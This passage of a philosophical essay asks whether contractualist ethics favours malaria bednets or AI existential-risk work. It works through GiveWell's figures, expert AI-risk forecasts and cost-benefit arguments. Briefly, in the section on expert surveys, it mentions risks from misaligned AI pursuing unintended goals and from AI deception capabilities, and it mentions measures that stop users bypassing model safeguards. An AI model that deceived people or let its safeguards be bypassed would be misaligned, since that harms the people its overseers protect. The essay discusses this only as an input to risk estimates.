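Arthur knows who his ten patients are and that they will die without treatment, but a donor to AMF cannot know which of the children who get nets would otherwise have died of malaria. Most would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that recommends AMF, gives this as the main reason a $5 net does not save a life for $5. Many children avoid infection by luck, many who catch malaria recover, and nets wear out or go unused.

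A net also gives each child only a somewhat better chance of survival, so on the ex ante view, each child's claim to a net is much weaker than a claim to be saved from certain death.

### What a net does for one child

GiveWell's figures for individual grants show how weak. In 2025 it recommended $9.6 million for a campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The table's figures for that campaign come from GiveWell (2026). Its estimate for Nigeria comes from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which covers a grant made in December 2024. The last row is the product of the three rows above it.

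| | Ituri, best guess | Ituri, 25th to 75th percentile | Nigeria, best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk that malaria kills a child under five | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 0.68% |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 50% | 40% to 60% | 55% |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Cut in one child's risk of death | 0.83% (1 in 120) | 0.18% to 2.1% | 0.45% (1 in 220) |

The range in the last row is wider than a true middle range because its ends are calculated with all three inputs low or all three high.

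GiveWell expects the Ituri grant to put 300,000 more children under nets. Cutting each child's risk of death by 0.83 percentage points would avert about 2,500 deaths, which matches GiveWell's total. The grant costs $32 per additional child and, after GiveWell's further adjustments, $3,700 per life saved. In Nigeria, saving a life costs about $4,300. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a much larger grant of $276 million for nets across the DRC, at about $6 per additional net. GiveWell expects it to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

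The death rate is the least certain input, because records of what children die from are poor where malaria is common. The evidence that nets work is better, and comes mainly from trials. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses these to estimate that each year of effective protection cuts malaria deaths by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell also compared Congolese children born just before and just after net campaigns. Those born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality, though the margin of error in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* just includes no effect. Protection also fades, as over 80% of babies sleep under a net just after a campaign but only about half do two years later.

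Suppose a project to prevent catastrophe would cut everyone's risk of death by one in 10,000. A child in Ituri would gain about 80 times as much from a net as from the project. That ratio is large, but far smaller than the ratio of roughly two million to one between Arthur's patients and the people his research would protect.

Average risk reductions may understate the strongest individual claims, which matter most to a contractualist. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay considers people with weak immune systems. If 30% of them would catch malaria in a year and half of those would die, preventing malaria would cut their risk of dying that year by 15 percentage points. The commenter calls this a naive estimate, since some people catch malaria several times in a year and families may already take extra care of a vulnerable relative.

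On the other hand, a small donor does not choose which children get nets. Fischer and his co-author compare an ordinary gift to picking some people at random from a region and giving each a net. If a $3,700 gift could help any of the 300,000 children in Ituri, it would cut each child's risk by only about one in 300,000. The essay gives the same figure for an effort to reduce the largest human-made risk other than AI. But $3,700 would not pay for such an effort. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $3,700 would cut the risk from AI by about one in 27 billion.

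### Almost certainly saving someone

Fischer and his co-author point out that a gift to AMF is very likely to make a difference, because malaria deaths are largely independent. If they were fully independent, a gift of $3,700 would have about a 63% chance of saving at least one person, and a gift of $17,000 about a 99% chance. A gift of $1 million would save about 270 people, with a negligible chance of saving nobody. The catastrophe project would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but there is a 99.99% chance that it would not affect whether anyone lives or dies.

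Malaria deaths are not perfectly independent. Fighting can stop a whole campaign, as it recently did in two Congolese provinces, and mosquitoes can become resistant to the insecticide. GiveWell could also be wrong about the death rate everywhere at once. These shared risks make the number of lives saved less predictable, but a large gift spread over several campaigns would still almost certainly save someone.

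However, this certainty strengthens the case for nets on the ex post view but not on the essay's ex ante view, where a child's claim depends only on her own risk. The ex post view therefore supports nets more firmly than the essay's view does.

### Mary and the billion-dollar cure

Another commenter on the essay argues that contractualism does not even favour AMF. Suppose Mary has a rare disease that will almost certainly kill her, painfully, and curing her would cost $1 billion, or about $3 for each of 330 million Americans. Nobody's claim to keep $3 is nearly as strong as Mary's claim to live, so it seems everyone should pay.

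The commenter then points out that $3 is close to the price of a bednet, so the same money could buy nets for hundreds of millions of people. At GiveWell's current, higher cost of $32 per additional child, $1 billion would protect about 31 million children and save about 260,000 lives, if all of it could be spent as effectively as the Ituri grant. Mary's claim is still about 120 times as strong as any one child's, so she gets the money if claims can't be added up.

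The commenter takes this as a reductio of contractualism as a guide to allocating limited resources. It turns people's known bias toward sympathizing more with identifiable victims into a moral principle. This is the statistical lives problem applied to a real charity instead of a lottery. The problem does not arise on the ex post view, because the children who would die have claims about as strong as Mary's, and there are far more of them.

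Mary's cure is an extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to people the donor knows. A third commenter, who thinks the ex ante view is clearly false, suggests that it would favour such people if they were needy, even if they would gain over 100 times less than someone whose life a net saves. On the made-up scale where certain death is 100 and paraplegia 40, a child's claim to a net in Ituri is 0.83. A friend whom you could certainly spare a harm one fortieth as bad as paraplegia would have a stronger claim, of 1.

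Fischer and his co-author discuss a similar choice in the essay. They doubt that contractualism favours homeless people in a rich country over much poorer people abroad, even if fellow citizens have somewhat stronger claims. But they assume that the aid sent abroad does far more for each recipient. That may be true of treating a dying child, but it is much less clear for a net, since a room could easily be worth more to someone sleeping on the street than a 0.83% cut in their risk of death. Strengthening the claims of the worst off would help the child only if the increase were large enough.

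### Can risks of death be added up?

Fischer first replies with a suggestion from the reader who raised the case of weak immune systems. Perhaps a risk of death, however small, is always relevant to another risk of death, while the pleasure of an ice cream never is. The children's claims could then be added up and would outweigh Mary's, but the pleasures Americans could buy with $3 each could not be added up against her claim.

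A contractualist needs some reason to let the weaker claims add up, and the essay offers one that extends Scanlon's tiebreak argument. Suppose you can either save Nora's life or prevent some number of other people from becoming paraplegic. If there is only one other person, you should save Nora. If there are two, simply saving Nora would ignore the second person, so perhaps you should hold a lottery weighted heavily towards Nora. Each additional person should shift the odds a little more towards the group, until you must help the group.

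One commenter objects that this undermines the theory. Someone who saves Nora has noticed the newcomer's claim and found it weaker than hers, rather than ignoring the newcomer. That seems right, at least on the one-against-one version of contractualism that Scanlon has since given up.

The reply also conflicts with the essay's verdict on Different Probabilities, where Amy's claim probably outweighs 200 others that are each one-fiftieth as strong. Mary's claim is 120 times as strong as a child's, so if the 200 claims are too weak to be added up against Amy's, the children's are too weak to be added up against Mary's. Fischer would have to give up the verdict on Amy to use this reply.

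If every risk of death is relevant, as Francis holds, catastrophe prevention also becomes a candidate for funding again. The donor should then compare how many lives each option is expected to save for the money, which is the comparison the contractualist argument was meant to replace.

Could a threshold for relevance let the nets in and keep the project out?

1. For the children's claims to count against Mary's, the threshold must be no higher than one 120th.
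2. Each person's claim to the catastrophe project is about one 80th as strong as a child's claim to a net.
3. So any threshold low enough to let nets compete with Mary's cure also lets the project compete with nets.

A less ambitious project might still be excluded. If the threshold is exactly one 120th, claims to a project count against nets only if the project cuts each person's risk by at least one in 14,400. That would exclude Arthur's research and the essay's projects. But the Nigerian children's claims are only one 220th as strong as Mary's. Counting them requires a lower threshold, and claims to projects that cut everyone's risk by one in 48,400 would then count too.

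Curran's sacrifice test gives a better reason for drawing a line. Few people think that anyone must accept a one-in-120 risk of death to save a stranger, so the children's claims are relevant to Mary's. But someone might well have to accept a one-in-two-million risk, even if doing so only spared a child a one-in-120 risk. On this version, nets come ahead of both Mary's cure and very small cuts in catastrophic risk, as Fischer wants. The test does not clearly exclude a project that cuts everyone's risk by one in 10,000, and it does not give a precise cut-off.

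The reader who made the suggestion also raises a worry about the other end of the scale. Ice cream is surely relevant to losing one second of life. If adding one more second to the loss never changes whether ice cream is relevant, then ice cream is relevant to losing a whole life. The reader tentatively answers that some losses are not gradual, because dying early enough prevents a person from ever marrying, for example.

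### Cost and the options a donor considers

Fischer also replies that, other things being equal, people have weaker claims to large amounts of a donor's resources than to small amounts. Mary needs $1 billion and a child needs $32, so the child's claim might be stronger after all.

This could explain why nets come before Mary's cure without adding up the children's claims. It may even count against the catastrophe project, because nobody can buy protection from extinction for just one person, so each person's claim is to the whole cost. But the same payment would protect everyone. If we count only each person's share of the cost, a $3 billion project costs less than 40 cents per person and does about as well per dollar as nets. Dividing the cost this way amounts to adding up everyone's claims. Fischer does not say which way of counting is right, or how much a higher cost should weaken a claim.

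In another reply, Fischer suggests that contractualism need only rank the options that a donor already takes seriously. Few donors are considering a billion-dollar cure for one patient, so it doesn't matter that the theory would choose it. This fits Fischer's aim of showing that people who give contractualism some weight should not put everything into existential risk. But it makes the case for AMF depend on how the donor chose those options. If the donor chose them by expected lives saved per dollar, the selection already depends largely on adding up benefits to different people. A donor who is also considering a hospital's appeal for one dying child would have to choose the child over nets. Fischer grants that contractualism might require different priorities even within global health.

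### Aid with more certain benefits

Cash transfers avoid part of the problem, because a poor family that gets money benefits whether or not anyone in it would have caught malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) values averting the death of a child under five 116 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, so a 0.83% cut in a child's risk of death is worth 0.96 times as much as that doubling. If a transfer does someone at least as much good as the doubling, that person's claim is stronger than the child's claim to a net.

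GiveWell estimated that its December 2024 grant for nets would do about 14 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. On that estimate, a donor who chose cash because each recipient is sure to gain would give up over nine-tenths of the good the money could do if spent on nets.

Treating people who already have a diagnosis is closer to Arthur's choice. GiveWell has made a grant to MiracleFeet, which expands access to treatment for clubfoot, a deformity present from birth. The patients are identifiable and each benefits greatly, though the treatment does not usually save lives. Cheap treatments may exist for patients who would otherwise die, but once those ran out, a donor who insisted on near-certain rescue would have to fund more expensive ones. The commenter who devised Mary's case guesses that such a donor might end up paying about $1 million per life, enough to save some 270 people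 with nets.

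## How high AI risk must be to give each person a strong claim

A bed net in Ituri cuts a child's risk of death by only about 0.83 percentage points, so work on AI might reduce the risk to people already alive by as much. Many people who study AI think it could kill everyone within a few decades, and some put the odds at 10% or more. If they are right and the work makes a real difference, each living person has a serious claim to it. This reply to the contractualist argument doesn't require adding up claims or counting future generations.

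In their essay for Rethink Priorities, Fischer and his co-author raise this objection themselves and call it fair. They concede that if the probability of extinction is high enough and a donor can make a large enough difference, "that sort of x-risk work clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" (x-risk is short for existential risk). They attach three caveats:

- The danger must threaten people now alive, since any particular future person's claim would still be tiny.
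- An effort that lowers the risk by only one part in 10,000 gives each person only a small fraction of the benefit of escaping death.
- People disagree enormously about the odds that AI will cause extinction in the next several decades, and many estimates are very low.

They accept that someone with the right combination of views could put AI work first on contractualist grounds, but doubt that most people hold those views.

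### What the numbers have to be

On the ex ante view, the strength of a claim depends on the risk reduction per person, which is the fall in one individual's probability of death that an action brings about:

risk reduction per person = baseline risk × proportional cut

The baseline is a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe if the extra effort isn't made, and the proportional cut is the share of that chance that the effort removes. In the table, bold marks reductions at least as large as the one from a net in Ituri (1 in 120). Italics mark smaller reductions that are at least a tenth as large, which makes them relevant under the made-up threshold from earlier sections.

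| Baseline risk | Cut of 0.01% | Cut of 1% | Cut of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | *1 in 1,000* |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | *1 in 1,000* | **1 in 100** |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | *1 in 200* | **1 in 20** |

The AI risk needed to match a net is lower where there is less malaria. Cutting a 50% risk by a hundredth gives each person a slightly higher chance of being saved than a net in the Nigerian campaign does (1 in 220). In Ondo, another Nigerian state, GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* estimates that malaria kills 0.57% of young children a year and that nets prevent about 54% of those deaths. A year of that protection therefore gives a child about a 1 in 325 chance of being saved.

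The first column shows that the assumption of one part in 10,000 matters more than Fischer and his co-author suggest. Even if extinction were certain, removing one part in 10,000 of the risk would reduce each person's risk by only 1 in 10,000, about one-eightieth of what a net does for the child in Ituri. On that assumption, no level of AI risk would be high enough to give each person a strong claim. And if a person's baseline risk is below 0.83%, even removing all of it would do less for them than a net does for the child.

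Partial aggregation requires a smaller reduction in risk, because billions of claims to AI work can count together as long as each is strong enough to be relevant to the child's. If a relevant claim must be at least a tenth as strong as the child's, AI work has to reduce each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,200, so cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% is enough. That cut also passes Curran's sacrifice test if a person may refuse to take on a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to spare a child a 1-in-120 risk.

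On an ex post view without aggregation, the threshold is much higher, because a large donation for nets will almost certainly save somebody with nearly a full claim against death. If claims are discounted as Curran proposes, a 1-in-100 cut in a correlated risk gives each person only a hundredth of a full claim. In a one-to-one comparison, the claim of someone saved by nets would then outweigh the individual claim in every entry in the table. The concession therefore depends on the ex ante view, as does the argument it qualifies.

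### The child who needs a net is also at risk from AI

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the child in Ituri. In a choice between two gifts, the strength of her claim to one is how much better her prospects are under it than under the other. Suppose an AI project would cut everyone's risk of death by 0.5 percentage points. The net would cut hers by 0.83 points, so her claim to the net is only 0.33 points. A child in another country who would not get a net has a stronger claim to the project, of 0.5 points.

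| Reduction from the AI project | Better for the child in Ituri | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 points | The net | Hers, to the net |
| 0.42 to 0.83 points | The net | Other people's, to the project |
| Above 0.83 points | The project | Other people's, to the project |

Above 0.83 points, the project improves a typical child's prospects more than the net would, so the conflict disappears for her. The choice then resembles Frick's Vaccine 2, which was in every child's interest beforehand. A donor could tell her parents that the money went where it most improved her chances of survival. A child with a weak immune system, who would gain much more from a net, could still object.

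In the middle range she would still rather have the net, and the project is favored only because other people's claims are stronger than hers. This result depends on comparing the two gifts with each other. If each claim is instead measured against the donor giving nothing, hers stays at 0.83, and claims to the project have to match that full amount.

These figures treat all deaths as equal losses, but a child who dies later loses fewer years of life than one who dies now. Suppose that a small child who avoids malaria can expect to live another 60 years, and that the AI catastrophe would come in 20 years. She would then lose 40 years, two-thirds of what she would lose by dying of malaria now. To compensate, the project must do 1.5 times as much, which raises the two thresholds to about 0.62 and 1.24 points.

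Adults would lose less in the same catastrophe. Someone with 40 years left, for example, would lose only 20 of them. This matters a great deal to anyone who adds up years of life across the population, but less to a contractualist who compares the strongest claims, because those belong mostly to the young.

A high risk from AI also makes the net less valuable. If there is a 50% chance of catastrophe in 20 years, a child who survives malaria can expect 40 more years instead of 60, which lowers the thresholds back to 0.42 and 0.83. At a 10% risk she can expect 56 years, so the thresholds fall only slightly. Cutting that 10% risk by a tenth would give other children stronger claims than hers, although the net would still be better for her.

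### Does Curran's reply work for a risk within decades?

Curran answers the objection about high risks by saying that the strength of a claim depends on the size of the cut in risk, not on the baseline. This fits the formula, under which cutting a 1% risk by a tenth and cutting a 10% risk by a hundredth give people equally strong claims, since each lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Curran expects small cuts because we have limited control over the very far future, by which the paper means a thousand years from now or much later.

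This is plausible for the year 3000 but doesn't apply to a catastrophe that might happen by 2050. Efforts to prevent one would work through existing companies and governments, and people could see within years whether those efforts were changing anything. The efforts may still achieve very little, but showing that would take evidence about AI safety work in particular. The people in Arthur's case face the danger within their own lifetimes, but the case can't provide that evidence because Curran stipulates that the donation removes a one-in-two-million risk.

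Curran's exception for people who are badly off would favour the net, unless the AI project would do more for the child in Ituri too. Anyone with a 50% chance of dying in a catastrophe has poor prospects, but she faces that risk on top of poverty and malaria, so extra weight for the badly off would strengthen her claim more than most people's.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Some of the newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 included a question on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which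 AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Medians don't show how much the experts in such a group disagree, which is a lot. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all questions comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

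A catastrophe that meets LEAP's definition might spare most people, so these percentages can't be used directly as baselines in the formula. Under rapid progress, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 is 5%. If it would kill everyone, each person's baseline is 5%, and a project would have to remove about 17% of the risk to match a net in Ituri. If it would kill only a tenth of humanity, the average baseline is 0.5%, and no project could match the net. The figures for 2100 are higher, but part of that risk falls on people not yet born, whose claims Fischer and his co-author consider negligible.

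A larger survey from 2023 gives higher figures. Of the 2,778 AI researchers who took part, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. In the same paper, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question with a mean of 50.5%, but people who attend such events are not typical. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so the researchers' figures probably overstate the risk of death.

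If everyone would die, matching the net requires cutting the median risk of 5% by about 17%, but the mean risk of 16.2% by only about 5%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. A donor who takes those researchers seriously, without being sure they are right, has some reason to use a figure above the median.

The most extreme estimates are much further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. If such a catastrophe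 would kill everyone, a project would match the net by removing about 4% of the risk on the concerned group's estimate, but even removing all of it would not be enough on the sceptical group's.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that people mean different things by "doom". This makes it harder for a donor to justify choosing AI work over nets to a parent in Ituri. The case for nets relies on trials and estimates of how many children die, while the case for AI work relies on opinions, so the parent could reasonably ask why the donor believes the 20% and not the 0.12%. But the parent could also ask a donor who picks the low figure why they believe it, since the parent's child would die in the catastrophe too.

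### How much can anyone lower the risk?

There is even less evidence for the other half of the formula. The most direct evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 AI risks by 2030, first if governments and companies carry on as they are, and then if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

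For misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, the average estimate fell from about 17% to 9%. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, it fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts therefore expected reasonable efforts to remove nearly half of each risk. If such efforts removed the same proportion of the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, a baseline risk of just under 2% would be enough to match a net in Ituri.

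There are two good reasons not to rely on that calculation. First, Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so a 17% chance of exactly that many gives the average person a risk of only about 1 in 47,000. Second, measures that prevent accidents on that scale might do nothing against something able to kill everyone.

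Saeri and colleagues also warn against reading the fall as a measure of how tractable each risk is. Higher estimates have more room to fall, and some mitigations may already be under way. The survey described the efforts in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Biological weapons are a more concrete example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a study in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their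 customers and orders.

Those safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario, or 0.85 percentage points, close to the effect of a net in Ituri. But the net lowers a child's chance of dying, while the safeguards lower the chance of an event that most people would survive. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill one person in 80,000, so the safeguards would lower each person's risk of dying that year by about 1 in 9 million. A much deadlier epidemic would give people stronger claims, but the study did not cover one.

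Forecasts like these can change in response to experiments. A later trial tested how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, and their estimates moved closer together. However, experts can be badly wrong about the pace of AI. Most participants in the biosecurity study expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

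LEAP's two scenarios suggest that slowing AI down could achieve more than any of these measures. The median expert's risk by 2050 is 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the four-point difference is worth nearly five nets to each person. But the lower forecast is for a world where progress happens to be slow, and a deliberate slowdown might have a different effect. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the risk would fall somewhat without any help from donors.

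Economists face the same gap. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk*, finds that heavy spending could be worthwhile for the sake of people now alive, depending on how effective it is. Effectiveness is even harder to measure for a single project. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes direct estimates of how much risk a project averts as probably too complicated. Most projects involve too few people for statistics to show much, and few organisations have run randomised trials. The paper suggests studying intermediate steps instead, for instance by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a training fellowship with those who narrowly missed one.

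All the large cuts in risk in these forecasts come from action by whole industries and governments, and a donor can at most make that action slightly more likely. Suppose that everyone faces a 10% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, that a set of laws would halve that risk, and that a campaign raises the chance of those laws passing by one percentage point. The campaign cuts each person's risk by 1 in 2,000, about a seventeenth of the reduction that a net gives a child in Ituri.

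## The cost-benefit case from people alive today

Governments usually use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on public safety, putting a dollar value on a policy's benefits and comparing it with the cost. Several writers argue that, by this standard, governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

### The value of a statistical life

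For policies that reduce people's risk of death, the key number is the value of a statistical life. This is the total that a large group would pay for small cuts in risk that prevent, on average, one death among them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

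Economists estimate these amounts from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million. The EPA points out that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

### Spending $400 billion to protect Americans

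Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take their risk estimates from Ord.

1. Over the next 100 years, the risk is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together that makes about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe. An American's risk of dying in one within the next decade is therefore about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
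3. A package of measures, including AI safety research, prototype vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
4. The package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and so each American's risk of death by 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range when they wrote, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
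6. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if only living Americans count. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the cost. Adding a higher value of life and a lower discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

The size of the cut in risk is the least certain number. They support it only by saying that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about 5% of the decade's risk, while 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from one country's spending.

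The case for the pandemic measures is firmer. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a better basis for policy than longtermism, which could justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny cuts in existential risk. They argue that voters would reject such sacrifices, and that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much because it already supports the most effective measures.

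### How much to spend on AI

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and they care only about their own lives. The best division satisfies this equation:

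share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of life

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Suppose the risk is 1%, and raising safety spending by 1% would lower that risk by 0.01% of its size, an elasticity of 0.01. Multiplying the risk, the elasticity and the value of life in years gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

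The full model, in a draft from March 2025, assumes that the 1% risk arrives in ten years and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third, it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

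These figures look too high even on the model's own assumptions. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and spending it would lower each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The model seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

A smaller budget could still be worthwhile. Spending 1% of one year's GDP would cost $850 per person, so it would pay for itself if it removed just under a hundredth of a 1% risk. The first projects might well achieve that, though the evidence is limited.

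### What delaying AI would cost

Slowing AI down could also delay medical advances that would save people who are now old or ill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. It first compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

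If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the best delay is a few years at most. It is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, while researchers study the finished system. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls with time, it is best never to launch. Bostrom does not recommend a specific policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

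The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But only about 0.8% of the people alive die each year, which is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

The results also depend heavily on how much AI would improve medicine. In slides on a related model, Jones (2025) finds that people might accept a 33% risk of extinction for much faster economic growth. If extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these people would accept about 25%.

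The statistician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65.

### When everyone gets more than they pay for

The value of a statistical life adds up many people's small gains, which looks like the kind of aggregation that Scanlon rejected in Transmitter Room. But some policies can be justified without adding up gains across people. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) discusses "Easy Cases", in which everyone who benefits from a safety rule pays the full cost of their own protection. Suppose each person would pay up to $60 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death. A rule that costs each of them $50 benefits everyone, but at $100 it makes them all worse off by their own judgment.

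Split equally, Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $1,200 and reduce each person's risk of death over the decade by about one in 1,800. That reduction is worth about $1,570 on average to those already alive. If everyone valued it that highly, the government could justify the tax to each person separately, just as the authorities could justify Vaccine 2 to every child in Frick's case. The size of the population would matter only for calculating each person's share of the bill.

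This argument fits the ex ante view best. Judged by outcomes, the package will probably have made no difference except to leave everyone $1,200 poorer. The same is true of most insurance, but few people think that makes buying it a mistake.

### Patients who need the money now

The argument from each taxpayer's own interest compares the package with letting taxpayers keep the money. It does not show that the package is better than spending the money to save people who will otherwise die.

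Suppose the $400 billion could instead pay for treatments that cost $5 million each and would save 80,000 known patients. The package would save more than twice as many Americans in expectation. But each patient's claim is about 1,800 times as strong as any taxpayer's, and the package is not in the patients' interest. The choice is like the one in Miners, so anyone who would rescue the trapped miner has the same reason to treat the patients.

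Taxpayers could reply that the money is theirs. People buy smoke alarms and airbags with money that could have saved a stranger, and few think this is wrong. If each person may spend $1,200 on their own safety, they may presumably do it together through a tax. This is a good defence of a new tax for that purpose, unless the patients were already entitled to the money, but it would not justify taking $400 billion from hospitals.

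The taxpayers' claims may also be strong enough to be aggregated. It is far from obvious that anyone must take a one-in-1,800 risk of death to save a stranger, so Curran's sacrifice test does not clearly exclude these claims.

Much of the harm from delaying AI would fall on the patients themselves. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 10% risk of killing everyone, that waiting a year would lower the risk to 9%, and that a successful launch would immediately cure all diseases. About 62 million people would die during that year. The delay would still save a net 24 million or so lives in expectation, because it would improve the odds of survival for nearly eight billion others.

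However, a patient who is sure to die within the year would lose a 90% chance of survival, while each of the others would gain only one percentage point. If claims cannot be added up, the patient's claim is the strongest and the launch should go ahead. So refusing to aggregate does not always favour caution about AI. In practice, medical advances would take longer to reach patients, which would weaken their claims.

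Bostrom notes a similar but wider conflict, since people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

### Rich and poor taxpayers

An equal tax can also leave poor people worse off. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein 2023) uses hypothetical figures in which the value of a statistical life is $1 million for poor people, $20 million for rich people and $10 million on average. On those figures, after discounting, Shulman and Thornley's cut in risk is worth about $280 to a poor person and $5,600 to a rich one. If both pay $1,200, the poor person loses about $920.

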